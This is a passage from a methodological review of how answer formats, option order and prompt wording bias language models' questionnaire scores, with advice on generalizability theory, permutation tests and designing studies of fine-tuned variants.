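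The product also needs the probabilities of the labels, which many commercial models do not provide. Even where it worked, part of the gain in stability came from consistent mistakes. With the product, about a third fewer questions had answers that changed with the order, and accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. But the share of questions that a model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 percentage points. In about nine out of ten of those cases, the model consistently gave the wrong answer it had already chosen most often. These mistakes can be detected on a benchmark because it has an answer key, which a personality questionnaire lacks.

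### Agreement between formats

An average near the midpoint can come from a variant that is neutral or from one that follows the labels. The gap between formats, in the last column of the table, distinguishes the two. A neutral variant gives "agree" a probability of about 0.5 in both formats, so its gap is close to zero, while a variant with a label bonus of 5 has a gap of 0.99. Researchers therefore need to report how consistent a variant's answers are across formats alongside the average.

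Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in recent commercial models. They gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas, asked each dilemma 40 times, and swapped the option labels in half of the prompts. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" in all 40 prompts, so it chose each option half the time, as a perfectly balanced model would.

To measure how strongly a model commits to its choices, they used

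extremity = average of 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of replies that choose a given option. Claude Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.34, which suggests weak commitments. But on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, it mostly gave the same letter whichever option carried it. Extremity was only 0.17 on those 11 and 0.62 on the other seven. The low overall figure therefore came mainly from dilemmas on which the model followed the letter.

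Won and colleagues recommend reporting this share of letter-bound items beside every average. Researchers should then compare it with the share expected by chance, because a model choosing at random will sometimes favour the same letter twice. In their design, chance gives about 34%. Claude Opus 4.8's share, 61%, was clearly higher than this, but Claude Sonnet 5's, 50%, was not clearly higher. Where many items are letter-bound, they suggest reporting results for the remaining items alongside the full result, not in place of it, since those items are a selected subset.

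Their experiment also shows that a list of formats can easily leave out something that affects the answers. They first reached the Claude models through a subscription client, which adds its own system prompt. When they used the developer's API directly, the letter-bound share for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61% to 39%, and then to 22% with reasoning switched on. Swapping the labels could not have revealed the client's effect, because every prompt in the original run went through that client.

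Reversing a five-point scale can't distinguish a neutral variant from one that always writes "3", because "3" keeps both its number and its meaning. Replacing the numerals with letters can show whether the answer depends on the symbol "3", but not whether it depends on the middle position.

Ok and colleagues offer a finer measure that also needs no correct answers. The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the order, and the positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

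unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A flip rate of 60% with a skew of 0.1 gives the same unevenness as 30% with 0.2, yet the first model changes twice as many answers. Reporting both numbers shows whether a variant reacts often and in no consistent direction, or seldom and mostly toward one label. A similar tool exists for text classification. The Prompt Stability Score, which *PromptResponse* (2026) credits to Barrie and colleagues, measures the consistency of a model's labels across similar prompts, much as researchers measure agreement between human coders.

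High agreement across formats doesn't rule out every bias. A variant that agrees with every statement, or that always picks the neutral option whatever its label or position, is perfectly consistent across formats. Comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items reveals the habit of agreeing, but a preference for neutral answers looks the same as a moderate trait on both kinds of item.

### Two proposals without a direct test

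Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of a questionnaire's items. Reversing it on all items at once did not change their results, but they expect that a mixture, which they call untested, could separate bias from trait without the need to write reverse-keyed statements. Here is how it should work for a scale with only forward-keyed items and a true score of 2.5, after answers are converted to the normal response scale.

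| | Items with the normal scale | Items with the reversed scale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Leans toward high numbers by 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Leans toward agreement by 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always chooses 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The method removes a moderate preference for high numbers and also measures it, since the bias equals half the difference in score between the two groups of items. It does not remove a tendency to agree, and a model that ignores content completely scores at the midpoint. The method would therefore show which kind of bias dominates in the 56 models, which Meyer and colleagues could not determine from their own conditions. Because the two halves contain different items, a second run with the halves exchanged would be needed to rule out content as the cause of the difference in scores.

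Schwager and colleagues propose averaging a persona's answers over their full matrix of 625 prompts and comparing the result with the answers of people who complete the same questionnaire. They think this would remove the prompt artifacts and leave an adjusted prediction, but say they have not tested it. Averaging can remove only the artifacts of format features that the matrix varies. The matrix never reverses the order of the answers, so a preference for the first option would remain in the average. The full matrix also requires 27,500 prompts per persona for a 44-item questionnaire, though a random sample of it would require fewer.

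No published study appears to have tested either proposal directly. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* comes close to testing partial reversal, but it reversed the scale for a random half of the samples instead of half of the items. In its results, OpinionGPT's average answer on behalf of conservatives, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.45 in the original order and 0.32 in the reversed one. For old people, it was 0.55 and 0.26. Old people therefore score 0.10 higher than conservatives in the original order and 0.06 lower in the reversed one, and averaging the two orders leaves a difference of only 0.02.

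The same figures suggest that fine-tuned adapters can react to the same format by different amounts. Reversal moved OpinionGPT's averages by 0.13 to 0.30, depending on the group, and the prompted personas' averages by 0.17 to 0.23.

Several recent studies check averaged scores against an outside standard, although none of them measures traits. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had models rate the quality of research with 58 differently worded prompts. For the four models other than ChatGPT, the average over all prompts correlated more strongly with the reference scores than any single prompt's scores did. Averaging also means researchers don't have to identify the best prompt, which they could not do without reference scores.

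*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that balancing the order of a rating scale brought language model judges' ratings closer to human ones only when the judges had a strong position bias. The study averaged each judge's ratings on a five-point scale over ten balanced orders of the scale. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, Gemma-3-27B favoured the last, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. The comparison used the same number of ratings in a fixed order, so the improvement cannot come just from averaging more answers.

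In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the study closest to survey work, models gave the same answer in over 94% of calls, even when the target distribution was spread across several answers. Randomizing the option order and phrasing between calls reduced the distance to the target distribution by 21%. This reduction doesn't show that the new answers reflect the content of the questions any better, because a model that always gives one answer will usually come closer to a varied population when anything makes its answers vary.

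The census experiment supports the same caution. Averaging over answer orders brought the models' answers close to an even split, and after that the models largely stopped differing in how closely they matched various groups of people.

It is also unclear how many parts of the prompt a study must vary. According to *GYROval*, Brucks and Toubia varied five features of the prompt, each with two versions, and found that GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. Telling the model that the options were in random order did not help. The bias disappeared only when they combined all 32 versions of the prompt.

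### An average, the best prompt or a range

Researchers who measure abilities began averaging over prompt variations before those who study personality. *State of What Art?* (2024) argued that one instruction per task is too few to rank models, because paraphrasing the instruction changed both the models' scores and their order. It proposed averaging over a large set of prompts to measure robustness, and comparing models using each one's best prompt to choose one for a product.

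The main obstacle was the compute needed to test many prompts. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates how a model's scores are distributed over hundreds of prompts, using only as much compute as running two to four of them in full. It estimates quantiles as well as averages, so a researcher can report, for example, the score that a model exceeds with 95% of the prompts. How to choose the prompts remained an open question, and it matters at least as much for questionnaires.

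Later work has weakened the case for reporting the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the prompt that most often ranked first typically did so in no more than 60% of the evaluations, even with 200 examples in each. *Review Arcade* (2026) compared models that review scientific papers. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-smallest error with its best prompt (0.58) but tied for the largest when errors were averaged over prompts (0.88). Choosing a best prompt makes even less sense on a questionnaire, because there is no correct score to compare prompts against.

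One objection to averaging is that the result doesn't describe any prompt a user would write. If a company always uses the same instructions and template, the model's behaviour in that format matters more than an average that includes Roman numerals and double slashes. Weighting every combination equally is also a choice, and a pool full of unusual labels can make a variant look less stable than it is in ordinary use.

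The objection has less force when the score is meant to describe a trait. Few users give a model a personality questionnaire in any format, so the score interests researchers only if it is evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere. A score that depends on whether the options are labelled with letters or numerals is poor evidence of that. Still, the average can be an answer that the variant never gives. If it answers 1 in half of the formats and 5 in the other half, the average is 3.

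Reporting the range would make that case obvious. But a range depends on the most extreme formats, and it grows as researchers test more formats. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across formats and follows a normal distribution, the expected range is about 0.7 points with five formats and 1.1 with twenty. The standard deviation and the distance between two fixed quantiles do not grow this way. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026), estimates of a model's instability levelled off at about 16 prompts for five of six kinds of change.

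A correlation between two traits can have a range of zero across formats and still be entirely spurious. In the earlier example of variants that prefer the number 5 to different degrees, two unrelated traits correlated at 0.46 under both numberings. Averaging each variant's scores over the two numberings before computing the correlation removes this spurious correlation.

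## How many formats to sample and how to compare variants

The number of formats a study needs depends on how much the effect of format differs between variants, compared with how much their average scores differ. Researchers can estimate both from a small pilot study using generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement.

### Splitting up the variance

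Suppose every variant answers every item of one trait scale in every format. After conversion and reverse-scoring, each answer is the overall average plus seven contributions, and the theory gives each contribution a variance. The values below are invented.

| Component | What it measures | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Differences between variants in their average over all items and formats | 0.10 |
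| Item | Some items get higher answers from every variant | 0.25 |
| Format | Some formats raise the answers of every variant | 0.05 |
| Variant × item | A variant rates particular items higher than other variants do | 0.30 |
| Variant × format | A format raises one variant's answers more than another's | 0.10 |
| Item × format | A format raises the answers to particular items in every variant | 0.05 |
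| Residual | Everything else, including random noise | 0.40 |

The item, format and item × format components affect all variants equally, so they don't change how the variants compare.

To estimate the variant × format component from a pilot with ten items, researchers average each variant's answers over the items in each format, then subtract the effects of the variant and of the format. If the remainders have a variance of 0.14, a tenth of the residual variance, 0.40 / 10 = 0.04, is included in that figure because each average covers ten items, so the estimate for the interaction is 0.10. Similar subtractions give the other components. If a component is small, chance can make its estimate negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which applies the method to 14,400 automated essay scores, sets such estimates to zero, as is usual.

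With only one answer per combination of variant, item and format, the residual mixes random noise with the three-way interaction. Separating the two requires repeated answers, each newly generated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, the service that passed prompts to the models at first returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, so the noise appeared to be zero.

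Balanced keying can mask a format effect in this analysis. If letter labels raise a variant's raw answers by 0.3, reverse-scoring turns that into −0.3 on half of the items. The effect then moves from the variant × format component to the residual. Analysing the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately recovers it.

### Predicting the reliability of other designs

A decision study uses the estimated components to predict how reliable a different design would be:

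reliability = V / [V + VI / items + VF / formats + R / (items × formats)]

V is the variant component, VI is variant × item, VF is variant × format, and R is the residual. The last three terms sum to the error variance. Anand also calculates the smallest difference between two systems that a design can detect as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). The table applies both formulas to the invented components.

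| Items | Formats | Answers per variant | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 6 | 360 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Sixty answers give a reliability of 0.47 if they all use one format and 0.65 if they cover six. More items can't make up the difference, because all of them share the format's effect on the variant. If letter labels lower a variant's answers by 0.3 on every item, its score is 0.3 too low with ten items and 0.3 too low with a thousand. In the formula, VF is divided only by the number of formats, so with one format the reliability can never exceed

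V / (V + VF) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50

Anand found the same kind of limit when a single language model judges other models' answers. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 when the pool of possible judges included three weak, old or duplicate models, and 0.80 when it contained only six current ones. The limit therefore depends on the pool of judges or formats as well as on the systems under test.

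Drawing a new format for each item avoids this limit and raises the reliability of ten answers from 0.37 to 0.56. But that design can't separate VF from the residual, so the pilot study still has to use every format with every item.

### Two recent applications

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, from October 2026, had eleven open models with 1 to 21 billion parameters read 189 clinical interviews and rate each participant on the eight symptoms of a standard depression questionnaire. The design was fully crossed, so each model used every combination of five instruction templates, three answer formats (digits, letters, and letters in reverse) and two versions of the transcript.

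Stable differences between participants explained only 10.5% of the variance in total scores, while the choice of model explained 30.0%. Answer format explained 5.9% on its own and another 15.8% through its interaction with model, so averaging its effect across models would have hidden most of its influence.

With one model, template and format, the reliability of the participants' ranking was 0.37. Averaging over all 11 models, five templates and three formats raised it to 0.85. When the level of the scores also mattered, as it does for a screening threshold, the same averaging raised reliability from 0.11 to only 0.55. For correlations across variants, only the reliability of the ranking matters.

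The published components can also be used to treat the 11 models as respondents and their average ratings as scores, which is closer to comparing variants. For one version of the transcript, the reliability of the comparison between models is 0.55 with one template and one format. It rises to 0.62 with five templates and to 0.73 with three formats. The 189 interviews add almost no error, so adding more would hardly help. A response bias affects these scores in full, because all eight symptoms are scored in the same direction.

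The depression study also had the participants' own questionnaire answers as an outside standard, which personality research usually lacks. Internal consistency was high (median Cronbach's alpha 0.91) but unrelated to how well a configuration separated participants who screened positive from the rest (rank correlation 0.02). Agreement between differently worded instructions did correlate with this separation (0.71), but choosing the configuration with the most agreement gave no better results than a sensible default with digits.

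Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated variance components with restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that best fit the data. The method can handle missing answers, which matters when some variants often produce invalid replies. In one application, three language models judged the safety of 141 replies. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average rating, but the interaction between prompt and judge contributed 12.4%. The depression study also had a small average effect and a much larger interaction.

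The usual standard errors, which ignore variation across prompts and judges, were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political-ideology applications. With one judge and one prompt, collecting more data made the resulting confidence intervals less likely to cover the true value, because they narrowed around the average for that configuration. On human comparisons of chatbot replies, such nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons.

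In a decision study of the safety ratings, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats raised the cost to 120 times the original but reduced the error by only another 5%.

In another application, the exam questions of MMLU, all the prompt terms together explained only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. But Messing had left out a fifth prompt, which produced many cut-off answers because it did not ask for a letter. Including that prompt and counting its cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. An estimate of format variance therefore depends heavily on which formats the researchers accept as equivalent.

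Neither study measures the traits of fine-tuned variants, so their percentages can't be used to plan a study that does. The method of separating the components still applies. So does the reason for a pilot study, since a format with almost no average effect may still affect some variants very differently from others.

### Answers under one prompt are not independent

A shared prompt can also produce false positives when researchers test whether two averages differ. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied this problem in generative surveys, where language models play consumers and react to product messages. They wrote 50 versions of a customer's wish to buy sneakers and split them in half, as if the halves were competing messages. For each simulated consumer, the model answered whether the product was of interest. Both halves describe the same product,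 so a valid test at the 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time.

The sign test counts how many consumers prefer each message. If 35 out of 50 prefer the first one, the p-value is about 0.007 if their preferences are independent. But one phrasing can make nearly all of them more willing to say yes. If the first half happens to contain more such phrasings, most consumers will lean toward it, and the test will treat this one chance difference as many independent preferences.

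With 50 consumers, the sign test found a difference in 31% to 72% of the samples for nine of the ten models. The tenth model always said yes. Adding consumers increased the rate of false positives. For Qwen3 8B, with five phrasings and five repeats, the rate rose from 28% with 10 consumers to 71% with 50.

Helm and Priebe's alternative test uses phrasings as the unit of analysis:

1. For each pair of phrasings, one per message, average the difference in answers over all consumers.
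2. Average these differences over all the pairs.
3. Reverse the sign of each pair's difference at random, recompute the average, and repeat this many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

With 50 consumers, this test found a false difference in 2% to 8% of the samples. The mathematical model behind it needs one correction because, as printed, it gives both messages in a pair the same shift from phrasing. That shift would cancel in the subtraction, so it could not cause false positives in the sign test. The false positives in the experiment arise because the two halves contain different phrasings.

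The test can also compare a variant with its base model. A 60-item questionnaire in one format provides 60 answers but only one observation of how the two models differ in that format. Researchers would compute the difference in trait scores in each format, then average the differences under every possible combination of reversed signs. Five formats are too few to reach p < 0.05. They allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the original signs and their complete reversal always give averages equally far from zero, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32 = 0.0625. The minimum is 0.031 with six formats and 0.002 with ten.

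The same limit may explain part of Helm and Priebe's advice to use a limited number of queries on more phrasings instead of more repeats. When they compared sneakers with boots, using Ministral 14B and 50 consumers, their test detected a difference in 49% of samples with five phrasings and 20 repeats, and in every sample with 20 phrasings and five repeats.

### A study of fine-tuned variants

A study that could detect a format factor across variants might go as follows:

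1. Fine-tune one base model on many different datasets, with two training runs for at least some of them.
2. Choose a questionnaire with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for every trait.
3. Draw 20 formats at random, and give the same 20 to every variant and to the base model.
4. Score every trait separately in each format.
5. Correlate the scores across variants, and arrange the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix with the formats as methods.
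6. Measure each variant's format sensitivity and compare it with how far its trait scores moved from those of the base model.

With 60 items, 50 variants and the base model, this takes 61,200 answers, about a quarter as many as in the 25-model questionnaire study. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar matrix for testing language models' abilities, where some of the methods are prompts in different languages.

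Measuring five traits in 20 formats gives 100 scores per variant and 4,950 correlations between pairs of scores. Of these, 950 compare the same trait in two formats, 200 compare different traits in one format, and 3,800 compare different traits in different formats. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Result | Format factor | Real common change in traits |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different formats | Low correlation | High correlation |
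| Different traits | Correlate more strongly within one format than between formats | Correlate about equally within and between formats |
| Correlation between traits after averaging over formats | Shrinks | Stays the same or grows, because averaging removes noise |
| Variants whose format sensitivity changed most | Have the largest shifts in trait scores | Have no larger shifts than the others |
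| Scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items | Often disagree within a format | Agree |
| Behaviour in other tasks | Does not follow the scores | Follows the scores |

No single row is conclusive. For example, a tendency to agree with every statement produces the right-hand result in the first three rows, and only the comparison by keying reveals it. Loss of content weight can produce the same results if variants keep their rank in every format. Balanced keying does not reveal that loss, so researchers would have to identify it from the behavioural tasks and the link between sensitivity and movement toward the midpoint.

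Averages over the whole matrix can also mislead, because positive and negative correlations can cancel. In the earlier example of a preference for the number 5, reversing the numbering changed the sign of the correlation between formats. Researchers should therefore also compare the correlations for two groups: pairs of formats that share a feature and pairs that don't.

The result may also differ between traits. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, respectfulness and emotional volatility met all of Campbell and Fiske's requirements in every test. Only 18% of tests showed creative imagination correlating more strongly with itself across methods than with other traits within a method.

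A simple sensitivity score is the standard deviation of a variant's trait score across the 20 formats, averaged over traits. But a real change in a trait can also raise this number. A variant that moves from 4.9 to 3.5 on agreeableness has room to vary in both directions, so its scores may spread out more even if format affects it no more than before. To avoid this, researchers could measure sensitivity on items unrelated to the traits, such as those in the questionnaire about a meaningless word that Plisiecki and colleagues used.

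Researchers should then compare format sensitivity with two measures of change: the absolute size of each shift and how far it moves the score toward the midpoint. Sensitivity could have almost no correlation with signed shifts even if format caused all of them, because a format-dependent bias may raise one variant's scores and lower another's.

Such a correlation would not show that the change in sensitivity caused the shifts, since more intensive training might produce both. An experiment could test this by training pairs of variants on the same texts, using one chat template for the first variant and many for the second. If the two variants differ in both sensitivity and trait scores, the texts cannot explain the difference. The earlier results on multi-format training suggest that researchers would have to check whether the extra templates did change sensitivity.

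### How many variants

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* shows that collecting many answers helps little when there are few respondents. The 25 models, from 17 developers, gave 258,097 answers. Yet the study's largest correlation with a Big Five trait, the 0.53 between boldness and extraversion mentioned earlier, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.77 even before correction for multiple comparisons. After correction for 25 comparisons, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.59 to be significant. The study estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

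It also directly compares two ways of measuring its 12 candidate traits: rating items and short scenarios with four possible replies. The two methods' rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The scenarios differ from the rating items in content as well as format, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of format.

Reliability estimates also need many respondents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed models with four benchmarks and four kinds of scaffold, the software that runs a model through a task. It dropped one model that was missing a single combination, leaving five. The estimated reliability was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether reliability was low or high. The smallest detectable difference is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the variance between respondents. In Anand's data,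 its interval was about ±7%, while the interval for the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate.

Fifty variants of one base model are usually worth less than 50 independent respondents. Variants trained on the same dataset tend to resemble one another, and related datasets add further overlap. If a study trains m variants on each dataset, and variants from the same dataset correlate at r₁ on one trait and r₂ on the other, then for testing whether the two traits are related, the effective number of variants is roughly

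number of variants / [1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂]

Forty variants from eight datasets, with five training runs per dataset and both correlations at 0.8, provide about as much information as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.64) = 11 independent variants. New datasets therefore add more information than extra runs on old ones, and confidence intervals should come from resampling whole datasets instead of single variants.

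Comparing variants of a single base model raises a separate problem, because the base model may determine which traits or answering habits are easy to change. A correlation across the variants may therefore hold only for that base model, however many variants are tested. To extend the conclusion to other models, researchers would need to repeat the study with several base models and count each one as a single case.

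Models from one family can also respond to a prompt in similar ways. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* compared seven models and estimated the average difference between families at about zero, but the interaction between family and prompt wrapper accounted for 9.3% of the variance. Separate models from one developer are therefore not fully independent respondents.

Before training any variants, researchers can simulate the planned study to check whether it is large enough. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) generated synthetic studies with the same numbers of models, instruments, outcomes and repeats as its real one, and gave each simulated model a single set of preferences that all five instruments measured. Any disagreement between instruments was therefore due to chance, which provided a baseline for the real estimate. For fine-tuned variants, researchers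 can similarly simulate trait scores without any format factor, using the planned numbers of datasets, training runs, items and formats, and see how large a variant × format component appears by chance.
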